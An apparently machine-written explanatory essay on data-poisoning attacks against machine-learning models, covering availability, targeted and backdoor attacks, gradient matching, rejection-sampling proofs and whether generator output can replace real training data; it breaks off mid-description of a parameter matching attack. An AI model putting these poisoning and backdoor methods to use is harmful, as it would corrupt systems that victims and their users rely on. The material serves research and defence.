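# Does a poisoning attacker need data from the training distribution, and can a generative model supply it?

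## Where a poisoning attack uses data, and what the attacker may know

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. An image classifier starts as a large set of random numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model correctly labels the pictures in its training set. Developers gather training data such as pictures, emails or documents from the open web, users and other sources that nobody checks item by item, so outsiders can tamper with it. In a poisoning attack, someone inserts or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Researchers call whoever trains the model the victim.

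Most published attacks assume that the attacker has samples from the training distribution, the source of the victim's training examples. Someone who can insert a few hundred images into a scraped dataset may have no such samples. A generative model might produce images or text to use instead, but whether these are adequate depends on what the attacker needs the data for, which varies considerably between attacks.

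Poisoning attacks also differ in aim, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes three types. An availability attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs until legitimate users can no longer rely on it. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen test input while leaving its other answers unchanged. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of making a luggage scanner pass one particular bag as safe. A backdoor attack makes the model give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small coloured patch in a photograph. Backdoor attackers have to tamper with inputs after deployment as well as with the training data, but they don't need to know beforehand which inputs they will want to affect.

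Poison usually starts from an ordinary example $x$ with its true label $y$ and enters the training set as $(x+\delta,\,y')$, where $\delta$ is the attacker's change. If $y'=y$, the attack is clean-label, and a person who looks at the example sees nothing wrong with its label. If $y'\neq y$, it is dirty-label. The difference matters because attackers often cannot choose the labels. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a malware author who can get a file into a detector's training set, but the detector's engineers label it. Clean-label attackers keep $\delta$ small so that the label still looks right. For images, a common limit is a change of at most 16 out of 255 in any pixel value.

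### The two-level problem

Nearly all optimised attacks are attempts at the same mathematical problem. The attacker wants the poison whose presence in training produces the most useful model, and the victim's training run stands between the two:

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}\big(\theta(\delta)\big),\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\,\sum_{i\le P}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)+\sum_{i>P}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

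Here $F(x;\theta)$ is the output of a model with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the output moves away from the label. The attacker controls the first $P$ of the $N$ training examples. The first sum runs over these examples, and the second runs over the remaining clean ones. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the permitted changes. The right-hand side is ordinary training by a victim unaware of the attack. The left-hand side is the adversarial loss, which is low when the resulting model does what the attacker wants.

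The three aims differ only in that adversarial loss:

- For targeted poisoning it is $\mathcal{L}(F(x^t;\theta),\,y^{\mathrm{adv}})$, where $x^t$ is the chosen test input and $y^{\mathrm{adv}}$ the wrong answer the attacker wants for it.
- For a backdoor attack it is $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_s}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x+p;\theta),\,y^{\mathrm{adv}})\big]$, an average over all the pictures the model might meet from the class under attack ($\mathcal{D}_s$), each with the trigger $p$ added. This is the form that Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, use.
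- For an availability attack it is the model's ordinary loss on clean inputs with the sign reversed, since the attacker wants that loss to be large.

Solving the problem exactly means working out how the final parameters respond to a small change in one poisoned example, through every step of training. By 2012, researchers could do this for support vector machines, a classical kind of classifier whose training problem has an exact solution. It is harder for neural networks. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues ran the training steps backwards to calculate this response. MetaPoison (2020) differentiated through a couple of training steps at a time on 24 models. Geiping and colleagues put the computation MetaPoison needs at 8,893 epochs, or passes through the training data.

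Their own shortcut, gradient matching, has become the common approximation. Neural networks train by gradient descent: at each step the victim computes the direction in which a small change of parameters would reduce the loss on the current examples, and moves that way. Suppose the poison pushes the parameters in the same direction as the attacker's goal would. Then each step that the victim takes to fit the poison also lowers the adversarial loss. The attacker takes an already trained clean model, holds its parameters $\theta$ fixed, and adjusts $\delta$ to minimise

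$$\mathcal{B}(\delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\Big\langle \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta),\ \sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i\big)\Big\rangle}{\Big\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta)\Big\|\cdot\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i\big)\Big\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradient of the adversarial loss and the training gradient of the poison. $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

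Geiping and colleagues prove that if the victim's training gradient keeps a positive cosine with the adversarial gradient, and the steps are small enough, every step lowers the adversarial loss. The attacker can't guarantee that the cosine stays positive, because they align the gradients at one value of $\theta$, while the victim's model passes through thousands of others, from a random start the attacker never sees. In the paper's measurements, however, the average cosine stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, while on clean data it turned negative after an early phase. On ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, they changed 0.05% of the images by at most 8 intensity levels per pixel, and a standard network (ResNet-18) trained from scratch on the poisoned data misclassified the target 80% of the time. Crafting the poison took under four hours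 on one graphics processor; they estimate that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days.

An older shortcut, feature collision, suits victims who download a pretrained network and retrain only its last layer. The attacker alters a base sample until the fixed part of the network gives it almost the same representation as the target, so that the new last layer treats the two alike. Feature collision does badly when the victim trains the whole network from scratch. In the same test on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, Geiping and colleagues measured 1.25% success for the original feature-collision objective and 90% for gradient matching.

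### Four uses of data

These formulas use data in four places. An attacker can get the data for each from a different source, although people tend to group all four under "access to training data".

The most visible use of data is as base samples $x_1,\dots,x_P$, the ordinary examples from which the attacker makes the poison. Having more than $P$ examples to choose from helps the attacker. Souri and colleagues, who attack with a trigger that never appears in the training data, pick the images with the largest training gradients. On CIFAR-10, this choice alone raised their success rate, the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, from 34% to 63%. Drawing the base samples from that class also helps. When Souri and colleagues drew them from all ten classes instead, the full attack's success rate fell from 85% to 42% with the same number of poisoned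 images, and recovered to 67% with three times as many.

The $\theta$ in the gradient-matching formula must also come from a trained model. The victim's model does not exist yet, so the attacker trains a surrogate, which takes labelled data for the whole task. Geiping and colleagues note that to poison ImageNet they could use publicly available pretrained networks instead of training an ImageNet classifier themselves. But those networks were trained on ImageNet, so an attacker who downloads one still relies on someone else's access to the training distribution. If the victim's dataset is private, the attacker has no such network to download.

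The remaining $N-P$ terms of the training sum come from the clean examples that the victim trains on alongside the poison. An attacker who wants to simulate the victim's training run needs a stand-in for these examples, so Muñoz-González and colleagues train their surrogate model on the poison together with a surrogate training set. Gradient matching leaves out the clean terms because it uses only the gradient of the poisoned examples. Geiping and colleagues list as a side benefit that the attacker needs no precise knowledge of the full training set. Souri and colleagues retrain the surrogate several times during crafting on clean data plus the current poison, which raised their backdoor's success rate from 63% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 22% to 44% on ImageNet. An attacker can therefore craft poison without stand-ins for the clean examples, but a backdoor made this way succeeds considerably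 less often.

Finally, the adversarial loss of a backdoor or availability attack is an average over inputs the model was not trained on, so the attacker has to estimate it from samples. Souri and colleagues use a batch of training images from the class under attack. Muñoz-González and colleagues split their surrogate data into two disjoint parts, one for training the surrogate and one for measuring the damage on untouched examples. A targeted attack needs only one such input, the target itself, but even that may be hard to obtain. Cinà and colleagues treat knowledge of the test inputs as a separate assumption, and note that earlier work did not state it even though some attacks fail without it.

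The simplest backdoor attack, BadNets, requires only base samples, with no surrogate model or gradients. In this attack, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2017, the attacker takes some images, pastes a fixed trigger on them and gives them all the label of the chosen class. The trigger is the one feature that the mislabelled images share, so the victim's model learns to link it with that label. According to Cinà and colleagues, such triggers may work less well than optimised poison and are easier to spot.

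| Attack | Base samples | Data for a surrogate model | Stand-in for clean examples | Samples to estimate the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger on mislabelled images (BadNets) | yes | no | no | no |
| Feature collision | yes | no, if the victim's pretrained network is public | no | the target only |
| Gradient matching, targeted (Geiping and colleagues) | yes | yes, or a public pretrained model | no | the target only |
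| Gradient matching, hidden trigger (Souri and colleagues) | yes, from a large pool | yes | yes, for retraining | images of the attacked class |
| Availability attack (Muñoz-González and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes, the same data | a separate validation set |

### SpamBayes and the first surrogate data

The idea that a poisoning attacker might use substitute data predates poisoning attacks on neural networks. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a widely used email filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes gives each word a score, which before smoothing is $s/(s+h)$, where $s$ is the share of spam emails that contain the word and $h$ is the share of legitimate emails that do. It then combines the scores of the most informative words in a message. The attacker sends emails full of words that legitimate mail is likely to contain.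 When the victim correctly labels these emails as spam and retrains the filter, the scores of those words rise and legitimate mail starts to go to the spam folder. In later terminology, this is a clean-label availability attack.

The analysis represents the attacker's knowledge as a vector $\mathbf{p}$, which gives the probability that each word appears in the victim's next legitimate message. The best attack email $\mathbf{a}$ maximises the expected spam score of that message, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{m}\sim\mathbf{p}}[I_{\mathbf{a}}(\mathbf{m})]$. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail gives every word the same probability and sends every possible word. In practice, this means sending a dictionary, and Nelson and colleagues used an English one with 98,568 words. An attacker who knows the exact message to block needs to send only the words in it.

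Nelson and colleagues also tried a list between these extremes, the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. About 61,000 of them were also in the dictionary, and the rest included slang and common misspellings. The Usenet list did clearly more damage than the dictionary. It made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when the attacker controlled 1% of a 10,000-message training set. An idealised attacker who could include every possible word did even more damage. For the attack on a single message, they simulated an attacker with partial knowledge. When the attacker guessed 30% of the target's words, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 targets.

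*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) says that an attacker with a sample of the victim's legitimate mail copies its distribution of words, and an attacker without one uses a dictionary instead. The original experiments covered a little less than this. Nelson and colleagues thought it should be possible to derive an optimal attack of limited size from general knowledge of the victim's vocabulary, but left that to future work.

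The attacker's lack of knowledge does little to weaken this attack because of how SpamBayes in particular scores messages. Words do not interact, and a higher score for one word never lowers the score of a message, so extra words never hurt the attack. The attacker makes up for missing knowledge by sending more words. Once the dictionary emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained seven times as many words as the whole original training set. An attacker who works with images has no equivalent of sending every word at once.

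Four years later, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) turned the substitution into a general assumption. They assume the attacker knows the victim's training set, but call this "generally, an unrealistic assumption". Citing the 2008 work, they add that a real attacker could use a surrogate training set from the same distribution. One optimised poison point raised the error of a handwritten-digit classifier from 2–5% to 15–20%, but the attacker had the real training set of 100 digits, and the experiments never tested a surrogate. The SpamBayes study had not tested one either, since its attacker replaced a vocabulary and never trained a stand-in filter. For some years, the claim that surrogate data would work was therefore based more on plausibility than on measurement.

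### The ladder of attacker knowledge

Suciu and colleagues' FAIL model makes assumptions about the attacker explicit along four dimensions: knowledge of the victim's features, algorithm, and training instances, and the leverage to change an example. For the instances, they ask whether the attacker knows the entire training set, part of it, or only independently collected samples, and whether these are enough to train a decent classifier. They also warn that if the attacker has too little data, it may have gaps that the victim's data fill. Poison that exploits such a gap works better against the attacker's surrogate model than against the victim's model.

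For the question of substitutes it helps to use five rungs, from most knowledge to least:

1. The training set itself.
2. Fresh samples from the training distribution, without sight of the training set. This assumption is the sampling oracle, and several later experiments isolate it.
3. Samples of one class, for example many photographs of dogs for an attack on a ten-class animal classifier.
4. Public out-of-distribution data, meaning freely available data related to the task but drawn from another source, as Usenet postings are related to office email.
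5. A description of the task, such as "this filter reads English email" or the names of the classes.

Published threat models do not always specify what data the attacker can access. Muñoz-González and colleagues let their limited-knowledge attacker collect surrogate data "from similar sources", which could mean the sampling oracle or public out-of-distribution data. Terms such as "black-box" do not settle the question, because their use varies. In the survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a black-box attacker has no access to the victim's architecture, parameters or training data. The black-box attacker of Souri and colleagues also knows nothing of the architecture, but trains surrogates on the clean training set and picks base samples from it. A high success rate in that setting shows that the poison transfers between architectures, but not how well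 the attack would work if the attacker had different data.

Not every level of data access is enough for every use. An attacker with samples of only one class can use them as the base samples if every poisoned example will have the same label, or use them to estimate how the model will classify triggered images from the attacked class. But the attacker cannot use those samples alone to train a surrogate that distinguishes ten classes. The clean-label availability attacks on deep networks in the survey by Cinà and colleagues alter a large share of the training set, so an attacker who can carry them out already has most of the data.

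Unlike the others, a description of the task contains no samples. For a spam filter, the dictionary turned a description into usable data. For photographs or free text, the attacker would use a generative model, which learns from a body of data to produce new samples resembling it. There are three main kinds. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network turns random numbers into images while another learns to tell these from real ones, and the two are trained against each other. A diffusion model is trained on images $x_0$ mixed with random noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion that grows with $t$, $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new image, it starts with pure noise and removes its estimate step by step, often guided by a class label or a written prompt. A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a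 word, from the text so far, and generates text by sampling from these predictions one after another.

Poisoning research has used generative models in two ways. In several attacks from 2017 onwards, the model learns to output the finished poison, which, as Goldblum and colleagues explain, spares the attacker a computationally intensive optimisation for each new example. This does not supply any data the attacker lacks. In the second use, the model is a generator in the sense that matters here, because it produces samples that replace real ones in any of the four uses.

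The data access a generator gives an attacker depends on what it was trained on. If it was trained on the victim's training set, anyone who samples from it has indirect access to that set, much like an attacker who downloads a pretrained ImageNet classifier. If it was trained on other samples from the same distribution, it approximates the sampling oracle, with whatever errors it picked up in training. A generator trained on photographs of dogs supplies only images of dogs. A general-purpose image generator trained on the web supplies something close to public out-of-distribution data, but the attacker can steer it with prompts and so turn a list of class names into a labelled dataset. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal et al., 2024) synthesises base samples for an attacker who already holds the training set, so its results do not show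 what a generator could do for an attacker with less access.

If an attacker trains a generator on 500 real samples and nothing else, its output contains no information about the victim's data beyond what is in those samples, however good the generator is. A million synthetic images from it may still be more convenient for training a surrogate, and may even train a better one. A generator can give the attacker more information about the victim's data only if it has also been trained on another source, as a web-trained model has. The gain then depends on how much that source has in common with the victim's data.

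## What the mathematics requires of the attacker's samples

Some of the most precise statements of what a poisoning attacker needs come from a series of proofs by Saeed Mahloujifar, Mohammad Mahmoody and co-authors, which began in 2017. The proofs use methods from cryptography and hold for very general learning algorithms. In each proof, the attacker is on the second rung of the ladder, with a sampling oracle (or sampler) that returns labelled examples. The attacker also sees the training examples that have already arrived and uses the sampler to simulate the ones still to come.

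### What the theorems guarantee

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, consider a victim who collects $n$ examples one after another. Each example is open to tampering with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the attacker has no say in which. The attacker may replace an open example with anything the training distribution could have produced, so if honest data carry correct labels, the poison does too. Suppose the attacker wants a certain bad outcome, such as a wrong answer on one chosen test input, and this happens with probability $\mu$ after honest training. For a deterministic learner, the authors prove that an efficient attack raises the probability to at least

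$$\mu+\frac{p\,\mu(1-\mu)}{1-p+p\mu},$$

less a small error that the attacker can shrink with more computation. If $\mu$ and $p$ are both 10%, the bad outcome becomes 11% likely. The gain is small, and there is none at all if the bad outcome never happens after honest training. The paper also proves a limit on such attacks. If some model in the victim's class fits the distribution perfectly and the problem is learnable without an attack, it stays learnable for any constant $p$ below 1. Tampering of this kind can hurt the victim on a chosen input but cannot stop the model from becoming accurate overall.

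In *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018) model data that comes from $m$ providers, $k$ of which the attacker controls. The attacker can shift the distribution of each example those providers send by a total variation distance of at most $p$. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for disjoint ones. The paper's central theorem implies that the attacker can raise the probability of a bad outcome from $\mu$ to at least $\mu^{1-pk/m}$, again less a small error. An attacker with full control of one provider in ten can therefore raise a 10% probability to about 12.6%. The same theorem covers an attacker who can tamper with a random tenth of the examples, so it improves on the 11% above.

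The paper also states this guarantee in a linear form, $\mu+\frac{pk}{m}(1-\mu)$, which would give 19% in the same case. That form does not follow from the power bound, and a simple case contradicts it. Suppose ten providers send one example each, and the model fails only if all ten examples are of a certain kind, which each provider independently sends with probability $\mu^{1/10}$. An attacker who controls one provider can raise the failure probability to at most $\mu^{9/10}$, which is less than the linear form guarantees.

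The guaranteed increase in the model's average error over all inputs is $\frac{pk}{2m}\nu$, where $\nu$ is the variance of that error between training runs. If every run ends with the same error, the guaranteed increase is zero.

Attackers gain far more if they can choose which examples to replace. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proves that changing about $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ training examples can make any bad outcome with a constant starting probability almost certain. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) extends this to outcomes whose starting probability $\mu$ is as small as $1/n$ or any other inverse power of $n$. If the attacker accepts a failure probability of $\delta$, the number of changes is at most a constant times $\sqrt{n\ln(1/\mu\delta)}$. For a million examples,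 $\sqrt{n}$ is 1,000, or 0.1% of the data, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant. The replacements again carry correct labels. The attack samples completions of the training set to estimate how likely the bad outcome is after each possible next example. It replaces the example that has just arrived if the best available example would multiply that probability by more than a set factor, or if keeping the new arrival would cut it by more than that factor.

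Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, show that the victim can remove most of the advantage an attacker gains from seeing the entire training set. They compare an adaptive adversary, who sees the sample before corrupting it, with an oblivious one, who must commit to a corrupted distribution before the sample is drawn. If the victim collects a polynomially larger dataset and trains on a random subsample of it, the adaptive adversary can achieve almost exactly what the oblivious one could against the original algorithm. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, had already proved this for adversaries who only add examples, and for algorithms that use the data only through statistical averages.

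In the general theorem, the size of the larger dataset grows with the fourth power of the subsample's size. Some increase is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant give the example of estimating how many of $m$ possible values a uniform distribution covers. About $\sqrt{m}$ samples are enough when an oblivious adversary deletes data, but the victim needs about $m$ when the adversary is adaptive.

This result implies that hiding the dataset adds little robustness. But the theorem lets the oblivious adversary choose the best corruption for the exact training distribution, with unlimited computing power. The equivalence is therefore between an attacker who sees the dataset and one who knows its exact distribution, and it doesn't cover an attacker who has only an approximation to that distribution.

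### The rejection-sampling attack

Consider the attack behind the multi-party theorem when $i-1$ examples have arrived and the attacker can tamper with the $i$-th.

1. The attacker draws a candidate for position $i$ from the sampler, along with an example for every later position, which completes the training set.
2. The attacker runs the victim's learning algorithm on the completed set and gives the result a score $s$ between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no outcome, $s$ is 1 if the model fails as desired and 0 otherwise.
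3. With probability $s$ the attacker submits the candidate. Otherwise the attacker throws away all the draws and returns to step 1. In the efficient version, the attacker gives up after a fixed number of tries and submits a fresh draw.

The attack favours candidates that often lead to failure. Let $\hat f(x_1,\dots,x_i)$ be the probability of the bad outcome once the first $i$ examples are fixed. With unlimited tries, the attacker submits the candidate $x_i$ with its honest probability multiplied by

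$$\frac{\hat f(x_1,\dots,x_i)}{\hat f(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}.$$

If the bad outcome is 10% likely before the candidate and 12% likely after it, the candidate becomes 1.2 times as likely to enter the training set. When every position is open to the attacker, these factors multiply along the sequence, and everything cancels except the last numerator, $f(z)$, and the first denominator, $\mu$. The attacker therefore produces each complete training set $z$ with $f(z)/\mu$ times its honest probability, where $f(z)$ is the set's score. For a yes-or-no outcome, only training sets that cause the failure remain, in their original proportions. When only some positions are open, the effect is partial, and the theorem gives the $\mu^{1-p}$ bound.

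The sampler meets two of the four needs for data described earlier. It supplies the base samples, which the attacker submits unaltered, and stand-ins for the clean examples that have yet to arrive. If the attacker wants a high error over all inputs, they also need samples to measure that error. They don't use a separate surrogate model, because they train a model with the victim's own algorithm on each try.

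### Replacing the sampler with a generator

Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the distribution of a generator's labelled examples, and $\Delta$ the total variation distance between them. The attacker draws every sample from $Q$, while the victim's honest examples still come from $P$.

A standard argument bounds the damage to the attack. For any two distributions at distance $\Delta$, it is possible to draw a pair of examples, one from each, so that the two differ with probability exactly $\Delta$. Imagine two attackers who run the same attack, make the same random choices and draw their samples in such pairs. As long as every pair agrees, they do exactly the same thing. If the attack makes at most $q$ draws, the chance that any pair differs is at most $q\Delta$, and so

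$$\big|\Pr[\text{success with }Q]-\Pr[\text{success with }P]\big|\le q\,\Delta.$$

The bound holds for any attack that uses the data distribution only through draws, but it is weak because $q$ is large. With 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them open to tampering, and 10 tries for each open example, the attack needs about $100\times10\times500=500{,}000$ draws, because each try fills all the remaining positions, about 500 on average. A probability can never change by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative unless $\Delta$ is below 2 in a million, and it becomes useful only far below that. If the attack could raise the failure probability from 10% to 12.6%, guaranteeing that it keeps half that gain would require $\Delta$ below about 3 in 100 million.

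Ten tries is also a generous assumption. When the bad outcome has a 10% probability, all ten tries fail about a third of the time, and the attacker falls back on an ordinary draw. In the multi-party proof, Mahloujifar and colleagues use $16\ln(2n/\varepsilon)/(\varepsilon^2\mu^2)$ tries, where $\varepsilon$ is the loss that the attacker accepts compared with unlimited tries. In this example, with $\varepsilon$ at one percentage point, that is nearly 200 million tries per open example and about ten trillion draws in total.

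A generator is unlikely to come that close to a distribution of photographs (the discussion of general-purpose generators covers the measured gaps). But the bound is a worst case, so a large $q\Delta$ does not show that the attack fails. Total variation distance counts every difference between two distributions, including those that have no effect on training. Suppose a generator is perfect except that ten particular pixels always have even intensity values, while in real photographs each is even or odd with equal probability, independently of the others. Only about one real photograph in a thousand has all ten even, so $\Delta$ is about 0.999. Yet changing ten pixels by one intensity level would barely affect a classifier, and the scores in step 2 would be almost the same as with real data.

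The attacker needs the simulated examples to give a good estimate of how likely the bad outcome is. In the p-tampering paper, Mahloujifar and colleagues also study a more limited attack, in which the attacker uses estimates of $\hat f$ to decide whether to keep an open example or replace it once with a fresh draw. They prove that if every estimate is within $\xi$ of the true value, on a scale from $-1$ to $1$, each probability of replacement changes by at most $1.5\xi$.

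This result is used to deal with sampling error, but the algebra is the same if the error comes from a generator. Most of the draws then don't have to match $P$ in every respect, because the attacker uses them only to estimate $\hat f$. The distance bound applies only to the draws the attacker submits, about 100 in the example. Errors in the estimates can still add up over many tampered examples, so a generator with a consistent bias could eliminate most of the attacker's gain.

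### Attacks that need only an average

Other attacks depend on much less of the clean distribution. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, study gradient cancelling, an availability attack in which the attacker first chooses the parameters $w$ that the victim's model should end up with. Training by gradient descent comes to rest where the average gradient of the loss is zero, so the attacker looks for poison that makes it zero at $w$. Let $g_P(w)$ be the mean gradient over clean examples, $g_\nu(w)$ the mean gradient over the poison, and $\epsilon$ the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. The condition is

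$$g_P(w)+\epsilon\,g_\nu(w)=0.$$

The attacker starts with some examples and adjusts them to minimize the squared length of the left-hand side. Gradient matching, by contrast, aligns only the directions of two gradients and does not aim at particular parameters.

This condition depends on the clean distribution only through $g_P(w)$, a vector with one entry per parameter. An attacker with a generator uses $g_Q(w)$ instead, which leaves a gradient of $g_P(w)-g_Q(w)$ at $w$. Drawing more samples from the generator does not reduce this leftover gradient. No other difference between $P$ and $Q$ affects the condition.

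A model with one parameter shows the size of the effect. Let the loss on an example $x$ be $(w-x)^2/2$, so that the gradient is $w-x$ and training simply finds the mean of the data. The clean data have mean 0, the attacker wants $w=1$, and there is one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, so $\epsilon=0.1$. The mean clean gradient at $w=1$ is 1. The attacker solves

$$1+0.1\,(1-x)=0$$

and puts all the poison at $x=11$. The victim's mean is then $(0+0.1\times11)/1.1=1$, as planned.

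If the attacker relies on a generator whose samples have mean 0.2, the estimated clean gradient is 0.8, the equation becomes $0.8+0.1(1-x)=0$, and the attacker puts the poison at 9. The victim's real clean data still have mean 0, so training ends at $0.9/1.1$, or about 0.82. The error of 0.2 in the generator's mean leaves the final parameter about 0.18 short of the attacker's target of 1, but the attack still moves it most of the way there.

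Only the mean of the generator's samples matters in this example. If half the real data lie at $-1$ and half at 1, while the generator always returns 0, the total variation distance is 1, but the attack still works perfectly. A small real sample can also be better than a poor generator. If the clean data have standard deviation 1, the mean of 100 real examples is typically off by about 0.1, half the error of a generator whose mean is off by 0.2.

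For larger models, matching only the mean gradient is still demanding, because the gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, and the generator must match it at the corrupted parameters $w$, where the model makes many mistakes on clean data. For most models, the mean gradient also depends on more than the average example. In logistic regression, a simple classifier, the gradient gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong, so a generator whose images have the right average could still produce the wrong gradient.

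The same quantity determines whether the attack is possible. For logistic regression with two classes, Lu and colleagues prove that no poison can produce $w$ unless $\epsilon$ is at least about $\langle w,g_P(w)\rangle/0.28$, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Above that threshold, some poison can produce $w$ if the attacker can choose its values freely. An attacker with a biased generator might therefore misjudge how much poison the attack needs. Least-squares regression, of which the one-parameter example is the simplest case, has no such threshold, and any amount of poison can be enough if it lies far enough away.

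Lu and colleagues tested the attack only with real training data. They calculated the mean gradient from the clean training set and used random clean examples as base samples. For most models, they obtained the desired parameters by directly altering those of a trained model. With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, gradient cancelling lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 13.7 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for an adapted form of gradient matching. They list access to clean training data among the assumptions that may be unrealistic. The formula shows that one step of the attack doesn't need most of the information in those data, but these experiments don't show that the whole attack can work without it.

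### What the proofs leave out

The theorems on tampering cover neural networks in principle because they treat the learning algorithm as a black box, but each try requires a full training run. The example with 10 tries would take up to 1,000 runs, and the number of tries used in the proof would take nearly 20 billion. Several of the results also assume a deterministic learner, whereas neural network training starts from random parameters and processes the data in random order. An attacker who does not know those random choices can estimate only an average outcome.

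Gradient cancelling avoids the repeated training, but its theory is weaker for neural networks. A network's loss can have zero gradient at many different parameter settings, so cancelling the gradient at $w$ does not ensure that training ends there. Meeting the easily computed threshold is also only a necessary condition for networks, so an attacker with more poison than the threshold requires may still be unable to reach $w$.

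The tampering proofs also limit the poison differently from most experiments. In the proofs, the attacker can only select poisoned examples from those that the honest distribution could have produced. Clean-label attacks on images rely on pixel changes that this distribution would almost never produce, so the proofs do not show how well a generator's images would serve as base samples for such changes. An attacker who uses a generator also loses the guarantee of correct labels, since the labels are only as reliable as the generator that assigns them.

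Basic gradient cancelling has the opposite problem, because it may place poison far from any clean example. In the one-parameter case, poison at 11 would stand out among data that mostly lie between $-3$ and 3. If the attacker had to keep the poison within that range, the victim's mean could reach only $0.3/1.1$, or about 0.27. Lu and colleagues also found that the attack weakened when they clipped the poison to the range of the clean data. For a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, with 3% poison, clipping reduced the drop in accuracy from 9.6 to 5.9 percentage points.

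Finally, neither $\Delta$ nor an average gradient is a good measure of a generator's mistakes on rare cases. Suppose a model fails on the attacker's chosen input whenever the training set contains at least one example of a rare kind, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the distribution. With 1,000 honest examples, this happens 9.5% of the time. An attacker who can tamper with a random tenth of the examples, and has a true sampler and enough tries, can raise this to at least 12%. If the attacker instead has a generator that is perfect except that it never produces the rare kind, its total variation distance from the training distribution is only 0.0001, but the attack becomes useless. Unless a rare example has already arrived, every simulated training run ends without a failure, and the attacker falls back on ordinary draws from the generator, which can't contain one. The failure probability drops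 to 8.6%, slightly below the 9.5% without an attack. If the attacker knew which kind of example mattered, a generator that takes written prompts might be able to supply it, but the attacker couldn't learn this from the simulated runs.

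## Experiments with fresh samples from the same distribution

In the proofs, the attacker can sample from the training distribution, but the proofs don't show how much weaker a practical attack becomes when the attacker has only fresh samples instead of the victim's training set. One way to measure this is to run the same attack twice, once with the victim's clean examples and once with different examples from the same source. Yu and Sakuma (2025) did this in *Beyond Full Poisoning* for an availability attack on image classifiers.

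### The parameter matching attack

Yu and Sakuma's attacker owns a set of images and wants to publish them without letting others train useful models on them. The attacker changes the pixels slightly before release but leaves the labels unchanged. Earlier attacks of this kind work only if they cover the whole training set. For example, the error-minimising attack lowers a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 19% when it covers every image, but only to 91% when it covers 80% of them. A victim can therefore defeat it by adding some clean images from elsewhere.

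Yu and Sakuma suspect that the usual attack objective conflicts with the victim's training, because the attacker wants the model to have a high loss on clean data, while training lowers the loss on clean data from the same distribution. In their parameter matching attack, the attacker avoids this conflict by choosing a bad model in advance and steering the victim's training towards it.

Let $C$ be the images the attacker can perturb, $E$ the clean images the victim gets elsewhere, and $E'$ the attacker's stand-in for $E$. The attacker trains two models side by side. The bad model learns from $E'$ with correct labels and from $C$ with random wrong labels. The other model simulates the victim, and learns from $E'$ and the perturbed version of $C$, all with correct labels. At each training step $t$, the attacker adjusts the perturbations to reduce

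$$d=\frac{\big\|\theta^{\text{bad}}_{t+1}-\theta_{t+1}\big\|^2}{\big\|\theta^{\text{bad}}_{t+1}-\theta^{\text{bad}}_{t}\big\|^2},$$

where $\theta^{\text{bad}}$ and $\theta$ are the parameters of the bad model and the simulated victim. The numerator measures how far apart the models are after the step. The denominator is the size of the bad model's own step, and it keeps $d$ informative late in training, when the steps become small.

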